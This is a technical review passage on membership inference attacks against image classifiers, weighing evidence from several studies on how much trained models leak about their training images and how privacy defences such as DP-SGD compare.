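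In *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) trained target models to generalise well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three other datasets. In some tests they gave the attacker a large leaked part of the dataset, with labels showing which records were members, but this didn't help. Deeper networks were no more vulnerable than shallow ones, and the choice of optimiser or regulariser made little difference. They conclude that attack success depends on the generalisation gap, and that a model can resist attacks without having state-of-the-art accuracy.

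They measured success by accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. An attack that finds 0.8% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 50.35%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Their tests are therefore good evidence that attacks on well-trained models fail on average, but weak evidence that no image is exposed.

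They also cite a drop in the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack, from 93.5% on a model with 65% test accuracy to 51.7% on one with over 90%. The second figure matches a result for MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, so the two models seem to differ in their task as well as in how much they overfit.

The broadest criticism comes from Jebreel and colleagues, whose March 2026 review covers 13 attacks and 61 attack-dataset pairings. They call a target overfitted if its generalisation gap exceeds 10 points, and 27 of the 37 pairings with enough information to judge this used overfitted targets. They call a target competitive if its test accuracy is within 5% (relative) of the best published figure, and only 12 of the 50 pairings with a known test accuracy used competitive targets.

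The table gives their training and test accuracy figures for some of the CIFAR targets. A dash means the review lists no training accuracy.

| Target models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | – / 60% | – / 20% |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | not tested | 48% / 18% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 100% / 90% | 100% / 60% |
| Bertran and colleagues | – / 91.0% | – / 68.6% |
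| Zarifzadeh and colleagues | 99.9% / 92.4% | 99.9% / 67.5% |
| Best published test accuracy | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Lowest "competitive" test accuracy (calculated) | 94.5% | 91.3% |

The newer CIFAR-10 targets pass the overfitting test, but the CIFAR-100 targets miss it by more than 20 points. Jebreel and colleagues partly blame training on only half the data, since a developer would normally use all of it. They also mention that Zarifzadeh and colleagues reran offline LiRA with its original code and got a much lower accuracy than the 2021 paper.

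### How much the review proves

The overfitting criticism is convincing for CIFAR-100. The competitiveness test is harder to accept, because the best published accuracies come from very large networks pretrained on huge collections of other photographs. Of the six CIFAR recipes in Jebreel and Sánchez's main experiment, only pretrained CIFAR-10 passes both tests. Their regularised CIFAR-10 network, meant to represent good practice, reached 94.1% accuracy and narrowly missed the cut-off. Their pretrained CIFAR-100 network fell short by almost eight points.

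Jebreel and colleagues conclude in their review that no attack is effective, because none meets all of their conditions. But two of those conditions concern the target model that researchers chose, so an attack can miss them because nobody has tried it on a competitive model, which doesn't show that it would fail against one. They also rate LiRA's positive predictions as reliable on both CIFAR datasets, even when only 10% of the candidates are members. LiRA fails their test because of the models it was tried on and the amount of computation it needs.

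The pretrained CIFAR-10 network passes the test, but LiRA still found 0.8% of its members at a 0.1% false positive rate. That is about 200 of 25,000 images, eight times as many as guessing would find.

The half split can't explain the whole result on CIFAR-10 either, because Carlini and colleagues also identified about 5% of the members when they attacked a public network trained on the full official training set.

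The review also argues, independently of any attack, that an attacker could infer a person's private attribute with certainty from membership only if the training data covered the whole population, in which case everyone is a member and the attack is pointless. The argument holds against attacks that try to fill in a missing attribute. It is weaker for the clinic in Shokri and colleagues' example, where membership itself reveals the diagnosis and the training set covers only a small part of the population. The review accepts that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy.

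### Averages that hide exposed images

Aerni and colleagues argue that evaluations of privacy defences understate leakage because they use weak attacks and average over images that were never at much risk. They also say that these evaluations avoid comparing the defences with a practical form of differential privacy.

In one CIFAR-10 test, an attack found about 4% of members across all images at a low false positive rate, but it found the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. An average of 4% over 500 images could mean that the attack finds each image in 4% of the models, or that it finds the same 20 images in every model and never finds the rest. In the second case, the owners of those 20 images would have no privacy, but the average would be the same.

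Measuring each image separately is expensive, because a 0.1% error rate for one image only becomes visible over thousands of retrained models. Aerni and colleagues instead put together a small group of images that are likely to leak and measure the TPR on that group:

1. Choose 500 audit images and alter or replace them so that they imitate the most vulnerable data. They may be mislabelled, come from outside the normal distribution or have duplicates.
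2. Train 64 models. Each model trains on a random half of the audit images and on all the other training images.
3. Attack each model in turn, using the others as shadow models.
4. Report the TPR at a low FPR on the audit images only.

This gives 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so a 0.1% FPR allows about 16 false positives. Each model also trains on nearly the whole dataset, which addresses the objection to the half split. Aerni and colleagues checked that their setup doesn't inflate the leakage, since the shadow models share most of their training images with the target and this could favour the attacker.

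The kind of audit image has to suit the defence. For instance, a mislabelled image is a poor test of a network that learns its features without labels.

They applied this to five published defences that work in quite different ways:

- **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling too far.
- **HAMP** trains on softened labels and also makes the model's outputs less confident.
- **SELENA** trains a final model on the predictions of networks that had not seen the image in question.
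- **Data-free distillation** trains the released model on synthetic images.
- **Self-supervised learning** learns image features without labels.

The earlier evaluations underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. When tuned for high accuracy, DP-SGD, a differentially private training method, offered a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than any of the five defences, even though its formal guarantee at that setting was too weak to be meaningful.

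The 2021 LiRA paper had already found that DP-SGD can work well with almost no formal guarantee. Carlini and colleagues trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10 and found that limiting each image's influence weakened LiRA considerably, even without added noise. Adding a little noise with a looser limit reduced the attack to chance. However, these networks weren't very accurate. With the loosest limit, test accuracy was 84.0% without noise and 73.9% with the smallest amount of noise. With a limit half as large, it was 78.5% and 77.1%. Aerni and colleagues' tuning is therefore an important part of their result, because a carelessly tuned DP-SGD baseline would make almost any other defence look good.

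### Replies from both sides

The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts the criticism. It recommends that evaluations focus on vulnerable records and calls well-calibrated differential privacy a reasonable defence. A year later, Jebreel and colleagues disagree. They consider membership inference too weak a threat to justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy, since even a one-point drop could matter in medical diagnosis.

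This disagreement is partly about which images count. The 2026 results show that good training lowers average leakage, but an average can't rule out a few badly exposed images. The repeated runs are more informative. Jebreel and Sánchez's strictest test requires an image to be detected on at least half of its IN models with no false alarms. Among their regularised CIFAR-10 networks, no image passed this test in all twelve runs. The threshold is far stricter than a 0.1% FPR for a single image, so this result doesn't contradict the 99.9% figure. It suggests that extreme exposure is rare among ordinary CIFAR-10 images once a network is well regularised.

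Mislabelled images can be a fair test because real datasets contain mistakes, and a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms can be as hard for a model to fit as a mislabelled picture. But most people's records don't carry a random label, so a developer should report results for the inserted images separately from those for the ordinary ones. The ordinary images show the typical risk, and the inserted ones show how much the same training process leaks about someone whose record the model has to memorise.

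### A worked comparison: 27.6% or 2.5%?

On CIFAR-100 at a 0.1% FPR, LiRA detected 27.6% of members in 2021 but only 2.5% in Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison. The detection rate of the modified-entropy score, a much simpler measure of how confidently a network predicts the right class, rose from 1.4% to 8.9%, so a good explanation has to account for both changes.

| | Carlini and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
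|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide residual network | ResNet-18 |
| Training / test accuracy | 100% / 60% | 99.98% / 62.3% |
| Shadow models | 256, half of them IN for each image | 5, all of them OUT |
| Shadow data | Same pool as the target | Separate from the target |
| Non-members | About 25,000 | Probably 5,000 |
| LiRA | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Modified entropy | 1.4% | 8.9% |

The change of network can't be the main reason LiRA's result fell. The two networks have similar training and test accuracy, and when Li and colleagues also ran LiRA against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with 127 shadow models, it identified 34.2% of members.

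Even if the 2026 attack used only one query per image, that would explain little of the difference, because extra queries added only about 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 in 2021.

**Data overlap.** In the CINIC-10 experiment, LiRA worked as well with separate shadow data, so the overlap itself probably isn't the cause. But with separate data, Chen and colleagues had no IN models, and the lack of IN models lowered LiRA's TPR by between a fifth and three-fifths in earlier tests on CIFAR-100. Each shadow model also trained on only 80% of the attacker's portion. If that portion was as large as the target's training set, the target trained on a quarter more images than each shadow model. This could have made the target more confident on non-members too, but nobody has tested how much it matters here.

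**The number of shadow models** could explain most of the fall. The table assumes that an image's transformed confidences follow a Gaussian with the same spread for IN and OUT models, and that the attack measures how many standard deviations the target's value lies above the OUT mean. It shows how well the attack would detect a member whose typical value is five standard deviations above that mean.

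| What the attacker knows | Threshold for a 0.1% FPR | Chance of detecting the member |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean and variance | 3.1 standard deviations | 97% |
| Five OUT models, shared variance | 3.4 | 93% |
| Five OUT models, separate variance for each image | 7.9 | 21% |

A variance estimated from five values is sometimes far too small, which makes an ordinary non-member look extreme. To avoid these false alarms, the attacker has to raise the threshold and then misses most of the members. If Chen and colleagues fitted a separate variance for each image, this effect and the missing IN models would probably be enough to explain the 2.5%. If they used a shared variance, having only five models would matter much less, and most of the drop would need another explanation.

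RMIA identified 9.4% of members on the same network, also with five shadow models, so the LiRA result understates how much the target leaked.

Both papers used the true membership labels to choose the final threshold, so that choice can't explain the fall in LiRA's TPR, though it may well explain why the entropy score rose.

In 2021, the class-by-class part of the entropy attack came from shadow models, and the true membership labels set only one threshold for all images. In audit mode, Chen and colleagues use the true membership labels to choose an attack's settings, and their entropy score has a separate threshold for each class. With 5,000 non-members, each of the 100 classes has only about 50, so a 0.1% FPR within a class allows no false positives. But a threshold just above the highest of 50 non-member scores would flag about 2% of members (1 in 51) even if the scores were random. On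 fresh images, the true FPR would also be about 2%.

This effect should shrink as the number of non-members per class grows, and the entropy score's results follow that pattern:

| Dataset | Non-members per class (estimated) | TPR from random scores | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 25 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 50 | 2.0% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | 250 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
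| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

ImageNet-100 is the most suspicious case. The network had a gap of only 4.5 points, and LiRA and RMIA each found less than 0.7% of its members. Chen and colleagues also seem to have calculated the entropy figures differently. On CIFAR-100, every LiRA and RMIA rate is a multiple of 0.02 points, as expected when each of 5,000 members counts for 0.02 points, but many of the entropy rates aren't.

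The 8.9% TPR probably corresponds to a true FPR well above 0.1%, so it isn't good evidence that a simple entropy score beats LiRA at confidently identifying members. None of this proves that the 8.9% is an artefact, and part of the drop from 100 classes to 20 is real, since RMIA's TPR also fell.

The entropy score's lead in balanced accuracy is better supported. When Chen and colleagues set the thresholds using shadow models instead of the true labels, modified entropy scored 80.3% and LiRA 67.5%. In 2021, LiRA was ahead by 82.6% to 77.3%. With only five shadow models, a simple score can be the better choice for average accuracy.

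Some LiRA results also differ between Chen and colleagues' tables. LiRA's balanced accuracy in audit mode on CIFAR-10 is 56.19% in one table and 59.19% in another, while the RMIA and modified entropy figures are the same in both. A typing error could explain this, since only one digit changes. For the network trained with DP-SGD, LiRA's accuracy is 50.03% in one table and 52.01% in another. The other attacks' figures differ too, so the tables may report separate runs. The first of those tables also gives LiRA a higher accuracy without the true labels (54.17%) than with them, which shouldn't happen if the labels gave the best threshold. The CIFAR-100 baseline of 74.15% is the same throughout, so these discrepancies don't directly affect the comparison, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between LiRA's results.

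The 2.5% therefore understates what a strong attack can find on this kind of target, and Li and colleagues' 34.2% is a better estimate. Neither figure applies to a carefully trained CIFAR-100 classifier. On Jebreel and Sánchez's regularised networks, LiRA with 256 shadow models found 3.1% of members. That is close to the 2.5%, but this attack was strong and the result is low because the target leaked less.

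Two checks that take little compute would settle most of the remaining uncertainty. One is to rerun LiRA on the same five shadow models with a shared variance, then with 64 models. The other is to choose the entropy score's per-class thresholds on half of the test images and count the errors on the other half.
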